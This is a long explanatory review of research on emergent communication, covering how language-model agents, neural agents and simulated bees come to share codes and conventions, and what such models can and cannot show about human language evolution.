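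The speaker can do better by mentioning size only when it matters. One speaker wrote this plan in its notebook, with A for red, C for blue, D for circle and E for square, and the pair reached 88%. Its partner kept a list of whole messages and their meanings, so the two players represented the code differently.

Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the code. Talebirad and colleagues measured whether similar objects had similar messages, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. When they compared types of memory, pairs with the shared board were the most accurate but scored about 0. Pairs with only the record scored highest, at 0.35, although three-quarters of the objects shared their usual message with another object. Speakers with notebooks also sometimes gave an established message a new meaning, so the listener's experience with that message no longer helped.

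Talebirad and colleagues call their results indicative, because they used one model and ran most settings only once. The prompt also limits the results, because it tells the speaker to develop consistent messages, reuse them, and give different objects different ones. The experiment therefore shows how well the model builds a code when told to, not whether a shared reward alone would lead it to start one.

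### Groups that agree on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups of 24 copies of one model, using a game like the one Centola and Baronchelli ran with people. In each game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five games, and the prompt describes a game with one partner, without mentioning a group. No agent sends a message before acting, so the group agrees on an action rather than a code.

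The researchers tested four models, and groups of each model reached agreement, three of them within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, in about as many rounds, though a round has more games in a larger group.

When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups settled on A, because single agents already preferred it. When the choice was limited to Q and M, single agents showed no measurable preference at the start, but many groups still favoured M. The table also shows how many committed agents, which always play the other letter, were needed to overturn an established convention.

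| Model | Runs that ended on M | Runs that ended on Q | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 | 0 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 0 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 36 | 4 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The bias is clear in three of the models but less so in Claude, where a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The share of committed agents needed to change a group's convention ranged from 2% to 67%, while experiments with people suggest about 25%. Llama 3.1 groups that began on Q moved to M without any committed agents.

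The agents' early choices suggest how a group can be biased when its members are not. After their first game, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter 99.4% of the time if it had succeeded and switched 97.3% of the time if it had failed. If they always did this, a mismatched pair would swap letters, and the number of agents on each letter would never change. Agreement therefore has to come from how agents respond to longer records. There they treated the two letters differently, and such differences add up over many games. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time.

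With two letters to choose from and a memory of five games, an agent can have only 1,365 different records, including the shorter ones from its first games. A researcher can therefore extract the model's choice probabilities once for each record and simulate large groups without running the model again. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) does this for four models and eleven pairs of words. Above a certain group size, which depends on the model and the words, repeated runs always ended on the same word.

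Whether such a group has a convention depends on the definition. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) counts something as a norm only if repeated runs under the same conditions can produce different outcomes, so it denies that these large groups have one. Lewis's definition is more lenient and requires only that another regularity would have worked. In some of the large groups, the other word would also have been stable, but a group starting from nothing never reached it.

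### Codes passed between generations

In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) gave two copies of Llama 3 a starting code for 27 items, which were described in text by shape, colour and number, with three options for each. A program generated a random word for each item, such as "watopo", and put 15 of the words in the prompts. When a speaker had to name an item, the program hid that item's word, so the speaker had to work out a name from the others. The new name then replaced the old one.

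Listeners picked the right item about 70% of the time in the first round, when guessing would have given 25%. They later reached about 75%, but that difference could be due to chance. The words became more regular. In the most regular run, "su" came to mark one object and "pepi" two, but the words hardly distinguished colours.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then passed the words on to new pairs of models, in six chains of eight generations. After one generation, the models reproduced the words much more accurately. But pairs did not communicate better, the words grew longer, and the share of distinct words fell from 71% to 52%. They suggest the words grew longer because the models have no memory limit that would favour short ones.

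*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) later compared pairs of models with 15 pairs of people and 15 mixed pairs in the same game.

| | Two people | Two models | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the first round | 52% | About 70% | Not given |
| Success in the last round | 80% | About 75% | 66% |
| Share of distinct words afterwards | 84% | 62% | Closer to people |

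People had more difficulty at first and then improved, while the models improved little. The models therefore probably succeeded more because they had been given words and extended them in similar ways than because partners adjusted to each other. Pairs made up of a person and a model are better evidence of adjustment, because the two do not share their training. The words these pairs used were also more like those of two people.

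### When the players want different things

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models played small games for ten rounds without exchanging messages. GPT-4 earned 99% of the maximum possible payoff in games where one outcome was best for both players, but only 80% in games where the players preferred different outcomes. The paper is sometimes cited for the claim that language models are bad at coordination.

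In one such game, two players earn nothing unless they choose the same option. If both choose the first option, one earns 10 and the other 7, and the second option reverses these payoffs. People often take turns. Against a program that took turns, GPT-4 kept choosing the option that earned it more, so it matched the program only half the time. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 could predict the program's moves and that it coordinated better when they asked it to predict before choosing. Its difficulty was therefore in acting on the prediction when that meant earning less. The matching game has no such conflict, so this study provides little evidence on whether models can settle on one of several equally good options.

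Later models differ in how well they coordinate in the same game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the repeated rounds, while the largest Llama 3.1 model still mostly failed to coordinate.

### What the players share before the first round

Language models trained on similar text have much in common before they play, and copies of one model are identical. If two models both prefer the letter A, they can match without inventing a code, just as Schelling's subjects could choose to meet at Grand Central Station without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies such focal points in more than 20 models and compares their choices with people's.

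Training also gives language models categories to name. In a Lewis game with urns, state 1 is no more like state 2 than like state 3. Talebirad and colleagues' models read that an object is red, square and small, and have already learned to treat these as separate properties, so they only have to attach letters to them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues make a similar point about their own experiment, where the properties are common English words and the model receives each invented word already split into pieces. When both players are copies of one model, the speaker can also send whatever message it would itself interpret correctly, an advantage that separately trained learners lack.

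In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) had simple learners that knew no language attach invented words to images, which were all represented by the same fixed image-processing network. The learners came to agree on the words, but a comparison with learners that received no feedback from one another showed that most of the agreement came from their shared representation of the images.

The models may also recognise the game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed Flint Ashery and colleagues' rules to 14 models and asked what the rules reminded them of. Most models identified a coordination game and said a player should repeat a choice that had succeeded. Fewer predicted that the game would converge on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the models may be reproducing material about such games from their training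 data, and that disguising the symbols is unlikely to prevent this because the models could still recognise the game's structure.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models they questioned all responded as if they had a single opponent. Holding on to a first success, the strategy in the models' answers, would make agreement across a group harder, since different pairs start with different letters. Knowledge of the game also doesn't let an agent predict which letter will win, or explain why a few committed agents can overturn the group's choice. This is a good reply to the claim that the models recited the outcome, but it leaves open where their habits came from. An urn learner also has a rule for repeating successes, but the researcher wrote that rule and can change it.

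Researchers have several ways to limit the influence of training.

| Control | What it guards against | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings as options or words | Familiar words with existing meanings | Flint Ashery and colleagues, Kouwenhoven and colleagues |
| Choosing only options that a single agent finds equally attractive | Focal points | Flint Ashery and colleagues |
| Shuffling the order of options or examples | A preference for whatever comes first or last | Flint Ashery and colleagues, Kouwenhoven and colleagues |
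| A human partner | Identical training | Kouwenhoven and colleagues |
| Randomised labels and learners without feedback | Agreement that needs no interaction | Vera, without language models |

These controls address different parts of the problem. Flint Ashery and colleagues screened two random strings for any initial preference, but their groups still favoured one of them, so the groups developed a focal point that individuals did not start with. Talebirad and colleagues used arbitrary letters as messages, but kept familiar objects and used the same model for both players.

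Their learning curves are nonetheless some evidence that the players built a code during the game. With 27 messages and only the 20-round record, accuracy was 40% in the first 50 rounds and 66% in the last 50. Shared associations alone would have helped from the start. A more direct test would be to give the speaker's messages from a finished run to a fresh copy of the model with no record of the game. If the copy picked the target more than 25% of the time, part of the code would come from associations learned in training.

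Groups that combine different models can test whether agreement depends on identical training, but Flint Ashery and colleagues left them to future work. In *KoAGE* (2026), groups of agents coined Korean names for unfamiliar things, and some groups combined four models. Over 32 sessions, the mixed groups agreed on 31 names, so identical training was not necessary for agreement. But two of the four models proposed 25 of those names, and all four already knew Korean.

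## How far do the results carry over to natural language?

Language models have already been trained on English, so experiments with them cannot show how a language begins. Experiments with agents that start without a language might, but the code that Dubova and colleagues' agents develop has only a few of the properties of a language.

### What the four-action code has and lacks

In 1960 the linguist Charles Hockett listed properties that human languages share. The table compares the four-action game with human language on some of these properties and on other familiar features.

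| Feature of human languages | In the four-action game |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary signs | Present, since 24 codes work equally well |
| Agreement within a community | Present when everyone can meet, though agents then follow the code less consistently |
| Dialects | Present in a ring |
| People understand the words they use | Depends on the interaction network |
| Reference to the world | Only to the speaker's own next action |
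| Talk of absent things | Absent |
| Combining words | Absent |
| Taking turns, and asking again after a misunderstanding | Absent |
| New learners | Absent |

The players could even coordinate without the message. If both saw the same roll of a four-sided die before each round and chose A on a 1, B on a 2 and so on, they would match every time and use all four actions about equally, as a pair with a perfect code does. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. In Dubova and colleagues' design, the speaker already receives a random input, so giving the listener the same input would be enough.

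If the players saw a shared die roll instead of a message, they would still have to learn the same action for each face, and they could do this in 24 ways. An agent could also follow one rule as speaker and another as listener, because its network receives a marker for its role. A ring of ten agents could therefore develop the same local habits and the same split between roles without sending any messages. The die would be useless in a Lewis game, because the listener needs to learn the hidden state, which the die doesn't reveal. The four-action results are therefore good evidence about how a group settles on an arbitrary rule, but much weaker evidence about how agents learn to share information.

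### Messages made of parts

A language is compositional if the meaning of an expression follows from the meanings of its parts and the way the speaker combines them. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, give the example of "small cats", whose meaning follows from "small", "cat" and the plural "-s". Compositionality lets people describe things that nobody has described before, and it saves memory. If objects have six attributes with ten possible values each, there are a million possible objects, but 60 words are enough to describe them all.

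Researchers usually measure compositionality by topographic similarity, which is high when similar objects have similar messages. For every pair of objects, they count how many attributes differ and how many symbols one would have to change, insert or delete to turn one object's message into the other's. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between these two counts.

| | Regular code | Shuffled code | Regular code with a synonym |
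|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | *ac* | *ac* | *ac* |
| Red square | *ad* | *bd* | *ed* |
| Blue circle | *bc* | *bc* | *bc* |
| Blue square | *bd* | *ad* | *bd* |
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 | 0.71 |

A listener who has memorised any of these codes will always pick the right object. But someone who had heard only three messages of the regular code could work out the fourth, which is impossible with the shuffled code. In the last code, *a* and *e* both mean "red". Every symbol still has a fixed meaning, but the score falls to 0.71.

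Early experiments found that agents could succeed with unstructured codes. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), two agents exchanged messages about 64 objects that varied in three attributes, each with four possible values. They solved the task almost perfectly, but their symbols did not stand for single attributes. The codes became compositional only when the researchers restricted the vocabulary and removed one agent's memory of the conversation.

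Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, tested whether agents need compositional codes to describe new objects. They found that agents trained on a large enough range of objects could describe new combinations of attributes, and that this ability was unrelated to how compositional their code was. New learners picked up the more compositional codes more easily, even when their networks had a different design. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) disputes this last finding.

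A code without recognisable parts can still cover new cases. Suppose each object has two attributes, *x* and *y*, both digits from 0 to 9. The speaker sends the last digit of *x* + *y*, then *y*. For *x* = 3 and *y* = 9, the message is 2, 9. The listener can always recover *x* by subtracting the second digit from the first and adding 10 if the result is negative. The code therefore works for combinations that neither agent has met, even though no symbol stands for *x*.

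Later work questioned whether compositionality and generalisation are unrelated. According to Galke and Raviv, Conklin and Smith reanalysed the 2020 setting in 2022 and found that topographic similarity had obscured compositional structure, because it penalises codes with several forms for one meaning. Once they allowed for this variation, they found that compositional codes emerged reliably and generalised better. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) makes the same case and proposes four measures of variation. It points out that natural languages also vary greatly without losing the benefits of compositionality.

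A harder task still produced a useful code whose messages had no obvious parts. In Capone's game, one network sends another instructions for transforming a coloured grid. The message for a two-step rule contained the usual message for one of its steps in only 4% of cases, against about 1% by chance. But a new receiving network, trained only on messages from the fully trained sender, solved 11 to 12% of new three-step rules, compared with 0.4% when Capone shuffled the messages between examples. A new network could therefore learn the code and apply it to new rules, though it failed on most of them.

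### Partners that fit each other too closely

Agents may also develop unstructured codes because of how they train. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, studied a Lewis game in which the listener must reconstruct the object from the message. (This is a separate paper from the one on learning speeds in populations.) The agents learn by reducing a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the correct object. The loss is zero if the listener is certain and right. Rita and colleagues proved that the average loss is the sum of two terms:

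loss = H(X | M) + average D(best listener ‖ actual listener)

The first term, the information loss, is the uncertainty about the object X that remains given the message M. It is zero if no two objects share a message. The second term, the co-adaptation loss, measures how far the listener's guesses are from those of a listener that knows the speaker's code perfectly.

Suppose there are four equally likely objects. In one speaker-listener pair, the speaker has a separate message for each object, but the listener gives the right object a probability of 0.7. The information loss is zero and the co-adaptation loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. In another pair, the speaker uses the same message for two of the objects, and the listener knows the code perfectly. Half the time, the listener can't tell which of those two objects is meant, so the information loss is ½ ln 2, or 0.35, and the co-adaptation loss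 is zero. The total loss is almost the same for both pairs, even though the first would improve with a better listener and the second with a better code.

A speaker can also reduce the co-adaptation loss by choosing messages that the listener already understands, which favours codes that are easy to learn. This pressure disappears as the listener learns the speaker's code.

Rita and colleagues trained agents on 4,000 of a million objects, each with six attributes. On objects outside the training set, the information loss fell to nearly zero, so the speaker's messages distinguished them well. But the co-adaptation loss on those objects grew, because the listener had overfitted to the training messages and misread new ones.

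The researchers then started a fresh listener after every update to the speaker and varied how long it trained. With fewer than 50 training steps, the agents did badly on all objects. With 50 to 250, they did almost perfectly on both old and new objects. With more, they remained perfect on old objects but failed on new ones. The table shows the quality of the final codes, which the researchers judged by training another new listener on each code to separate its quality from the original listener's habits.

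| How the listener trained | Attributes right on new objects | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously, the usual method | 58% | 0.22 |
| Continuously, with the best standard safeguards against overfitting | 87% | 0.30 |
| Afresh each time, stopping before it overfitted | 95% | 0.39 |
| Afresh each time, for the best fixed number of steps | 95% | 0.42 |

Codes that generalized better were now also more compositional. The usual method produced codes within a narrow range on both measures, which may be why Chaabouni and colleagues found no connection. This connection did not hold for pictures. When agents trained on only 1% of a set of celebrity faces, stopping the listener's training early raised success on new faces from 39% to 69%. But codes that generalized better did not have higher topographic similarity, and even the best score in the table is far from 1.

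The four-action game has no new objects, since every message and action occurs in training. Agents arranged in a ring can still overfit to their partners by learning to understand only their neighbours.

### Short words for common things

In human languages, common words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. George Zipf attributed it to people's wish to save effort. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) found the reverse in neural agents, which gave the most frequent meanings the longest messages. According to *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022), the agents had an alphabet of 40 symbols and could send messages of up to 30 symbols. Messages of two symbols would have been enough for 1,600 meanings.

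Galke and Raviv explain that a network isn't penalized for sending long messages, which give the listener more chances to tell meanings apart. Suppose one meaning comes up 90% of the time and another 10%, and one has a one-symbol message and the other a three-symbol message. The speaker sends an average of 1.2 symbols if the common meaning has the short message and 2.8 if the rare one does. A person would notice the difference, but the agents get the same reward either way.

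In 2020, Mathieu Rita and co-workers added the missing penalty for long messages and made the listener try to guess the meaning as early as possible while reading. The agents then gave common meanings shorter messages. However, Galke and Raviv note from other work that too strong a preference for short messages can make communication fail.

The researchers changed the cost of speaking and kept the game largely the same, so the change in cost probably explains the change in the code. The result supports Zipf's explanation by showing that people or agents can use a code successfully without it becoming brief.

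### Learning across generations

Each generation of children learns a language from hearing only part of it. Iterated learning experiments reproduce this by giving each generation only a sample of the previous generation's messages.

Suppose a language has 16 words for 16 objects that vary in two attributes, with four values each, and every learner hears the words for 12 of them. If the words are unrelated, the learner has to invent the other four, and only about 10% of the original words would survive eight generations, even if learners never forgot anything. If the language is compositional, the learner needs only eight parts, one for each value, and misses one only if all four unheard objects share a value, which happens less than one time in 200. Compositional languages therefore survive better, even if learners don't prefer them.

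Galke and colleagues describe two pressures that shape a language in this way. One favours languages that are simple to learn and, by itself, leads to a single word for everything, as nearly happened in the human chains that Capone reanalysed. The other favours languages that distinguish meanings and, by itself, allows an unrelated word for each meaning. Compositional languages do best when both pressures apply.

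Networks show a similar effect when researchers periodically erase what they have learned. Galke and Raviv call this the most reliable way to get compositional codes from neural agents. Resetting only some agents, or part of one agent, can be enough. Galke and Raviv suggest that without resets, agents keep the first code that works and never learn a better one.

People and networks also seem to benefit similarly from structure in a language. Galke and colleagues repeated a language-learning experiment, originally done with people, on small networks and the language model GPT-3. All of them could eventually learn unstructured languages, but they generalized better from structured ones. GPT-3 had already learned from human text, so the small networks are a cleaner comparison with people.

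Adding new learners to the four-action game would test whether they adopt the group's code, but it would not make the code compositional, because a code of four unrelated symbols is already as small as it can be.

### Does inventing a code help agents learn English?

Early research on these games was mostly about the origin of language, but according to Peters and colleagues, interest has since moved towards building agents that communicate as flexibly as people do. One hope was that agents could first invent a code and then translate it into a human language.

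Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, found that agents needed fewer examples of a target language, or did better with the same number, if they studied it before practising with each other rather than after. In one game, agents had to describe objects with six properties in an artificial language where each property value had its own word. In another, they used English captions to pick out a photograph from ten.

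A smaller version with ten words suggests why. When the researchers first taught the agents some of the words, practice helped them make sensible guesses about words they had not been taught. When the agents practised first, they gave every word an arbitrary meaning of their own. These meanings helped them play the game but interfered with later teaching, which mostly corrected only the words it covered.

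### Foragers and bees

Two recent studies model much more of the world than the four-action game does, and both report codes with more features of real communication.

*From Grunts to Grammar* reports five of Hockett's features: arbitrary signs, speakers who understand their own messages, talk of absent things, transmission through a group, and compositionality. Its agents move around a grid of 25 squares, see only the squares next to them, and have a memory. In one game, they first stand still while two items appear at different times. They must then find the items and work together to pick up each one, in the order they appeared. They cannot see each other and can exchange messages only when on adjacent squares.

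Agents trained in a group of three succeeded 97.5% of the time. Without messages, they could have got the order right at most 60% of the time if each had seen only one item, by assuming an item that appeared in the first three of the six steps came first. A simple statistical classifier trained on the messages predicted when and where items had appeared better than chance. The messages therefore contained information about past events that were out of sight, and the high success rate suggests that partners used it. Few earlier games required agents to communicate about such events, and this is the study's strongest evidence of a language-like feature.

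The evidence for compositionality is weaker. Topographic similarity rose with group size up to about six agents and then levelled off. But the highest score came from two agents that also played with copies of themselves, and the researchers warn that such a small group may have developed a code that suits only its members.

The researchers also removed the messages in a game about which of two items is worth more. They looked only at cases where both items had high scores, so neither agent could tell from its own item which was better.

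| Messages | Agents can see each other | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 85% |
| No | Yes | 60% |
| No | No | 40% |

Agents that could watch their partners needed less information from messages. Similarly, two humanoid robots that carried an object together hardly needed to communicate.

Chrupała's simulation starts from honeybees that already communicate by dancing. Some species dance on a horizontal comb and point straight at the food. Others dance on a vertical comb, where they cannot do this, so they use the direction of gravity to stand for the direction of the sun. Chrupała asked how bees could have moved from one code to the other while still understanding each other.

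The simulation has 60 colonies of 80 workers. Colonies inherit traits such as how precisely their workers point and how often they follow a dance, and colonies that collect more food have more offspring. At first, the dances are vague and few workers follow them. On horizontal combs, precise dances evolved only when food was moderately hard to find. When food was scarce, too few bees found food to start dances, and when it was plentiful, bees could find it without help.

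Chrupała then rewarded vertical combs. For each of two assumptions about how bees read a dance on a sloping comb, a program tried 1,024 combinations of conditions, with ten runs each. At least one run completed the move to the gravity code in 655 combinations under the first assumption and 674 under the second. With the most favourable conditions, 95 of 100 new runs completed the move under the first assumption and 90 of 100 under the second.

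These studies differ in how much the researchers supplied.

| | Foraging agents | Bee-like agents |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied by the researchers | The tasks, a limited view, four symbols without meanings, a shared reward | A dance that shows direction, both codes, rules for reading them, a benefit for vertical combs |
| Produced by the simulation | Meanings for sequences of symbols | How precisely bees dance, how often they follow, which code they rely on |
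| Still missing | Taking turns to speak, a growing vocabulary | Learning during a bee's life, information about distance, signs nobody designed |

The bee study shows that a population can replace one shared code with another while continuing to communicate. It also has a counterpart in nature, which the matching game lacks. But Chrupała specified both codes in advance, so the foraging study is better evidence about how arbitrary symbols come to have meanings.

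### What a toy model can show

A successful simulation shows that its conditions are sufficient for agents like the ones in it. For example, Dubova and colleagues' simulation shows that separate learners can come to share a code without a central controller and without knowing who their partners are. The conditions shown to be sufficient are their whole setup, including the action penalty.

A simulation can also show that a supposed requirement is unnecessary. A single group of agents that describes new objects without a compositional code refutes the theory that agents need such a code to do it. Urn learners likewise refute the idea that every convention needs a prior agreement in words. But a requirement that does not apply to neural networks may still apply to people, since a network may have enough memory to use an irregular code that no child could learn.

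Failures are harder to interpret, because when agents do not develop some feature of language, the cause may be the learning method and not the game. For years, experiments with neural agents suggested that structure and generalization were unrelated, but Rita and colleagues found a relationship when they changed how long the listener trained.

No simulation of this sort can establish how human language actually arose, because different histories can lead to the same result. Suppose that two theories both predict dialects in a ring. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of their probabilities after one observes dialects is

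ratio before × P(dialects | theory 1) / P(dialects | theory 2)

If both theories predict dialects equally strongly, the fraction is 1 and the observation does not favour either. This is true of the simple naming game and Dubova and colleagues' neural agents.

Chrupała acknowledges this limit and says the results show what is feasible, not what was likely. A 2026 study that Chrupała cites concluded that the common ancestor of honeybees more likely danced on vertical combs. If so, the bees' dance probably did not evolve the way it does in the simulation.

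### The case for simple models

Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Computational Tool for Language Evolution Research*, separate the questions of what forms languages take, how those forms developed, and what biological and environmental conditions started the process. Most theories of how language developed exist only as verbal descriptions. Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer argue that this is a serious weakness, because the theories describe many influences interacting over time, and only a simulation can show their combined effect.

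Simple models have also made predictions that fit real languages. In the 1970s, Björn Lindblom proposed that languages choose vowels that are easy to tell apart by ear. Later researchers simulated interactions between agents equipped with a model of the human vocal tract, and predicted statistical tendencies in the sound systems of the world's languages. More recently, neural agents reproduced a trade-off between word order and case marking, in which languages that mark who did what to whom with word endings can let word order vary more freely. According to Galke and Raviv, the agents developed this trade-off without any special bias towards it.

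The best defence of the four-action game is still that researchers can change one thing at a time. They can learn from it why codes in a ring differ without assuming that early humans faced four unlabelled actions.

### The case against them

Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer also list what most models leave out. Many train all the agents through a central program, which has no counterpart in biology. Messages reach other agents without error, whereas speech depends on the jaw, tongue and lips and must be heard over noise. Agents rarely explore out of curiosity, although curiosity-driven babbling may have helped speech to begin. The naming game also assumes that agents want to communicate.

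Dubova and colleagues avoid central training, and the rewards in their game give agents a reason to communicate. But the agents still send and receive symbols without error or effort.

Galke and colleagues argue that neural agents differ from people in two ways that matter for language. One is that most agents only speak or only listen, whereas people do both. Only one of the 13 papers in their list of experiments has agents switch roles, though Dubova and colleagues' agents also do.

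The other difference is memory. People in a large group converge on forms that everyone can use because they cannot remember a separate way of speaking for everyone they meet, whereas a large network can remember one for each partner. Galke and colleagues suggest that compositional codes need a network too small to memorise a message for every meaning from every partner. But according to Galke and Raviv, shrinking the network is impractical because networks learn well partly thanks to their spare capacity.

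In 2024, Galke and Raviv reported that researchers had fully or partly removed three of the main differences between agents and people: the length of common words, the structure of codes and the effect of group size. This is progress, but the researchers knew what human languages look like and kept adding pressures until the agents matched them. Such a match shows that the pressures are sufficient to produce these features. It is much weaker evidence that they shaped human language, because a different set of pressures might have worked too.

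### Evidence that would decide

A model is more credible as an account of people if it predicts something its designers did not use to build it. An inexpensive experiment with the four-action game could test this. Ten people could sit in a ring, each linked to two neighbours, with four buttons to choose from and four unfamiliar symbols to send. They would switch between sending and receiving and be paid for matching, with the same penalty for repeated choices that the agents had. As with the agents, the payoffs would let them use the symbols one way when sending and another when receiving.

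If people in the ring also used different codes for speaking and understanding, the agents' behavior would have predicted an odd human habit that no one had observed before. If each person instead used one code in both roles, the split codes would be a feature of the neural networks, and the critics would be right that agents lack some link between speaking and understanding that people have. The existing human experiments cannot settle this, because their players either had no separate roles or had to use the same list of words in both.

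Researchers could test the explanations based on memory and effort by first measuring memory and effort in people and setting the agents' limits to match. They would then predict how much more regular a language becomes as a group grows, and only afterward run the experiment with people. A correct prediction would be much stronger evidence than a correct result from limits chosen to produce it.

The origin of language is harder to study because there are no records of the first languages. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) points out that researchers have evidence only from the two ends of the process, animal communication and present-day languages. It recommends starting with agents that communicate as animals do and changing their circumstances until something like human language appears. Recently formed languages, such as the sign languages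 that deaf communities have created within living memory, could provide a check on the stages in between. If a simulation developed word order, regular grammar and shared vocabulary in the same sequence as several of these communities, without being tuned to do so, that would be evidence about how human languages form, though it would not show what first led people to develop language.
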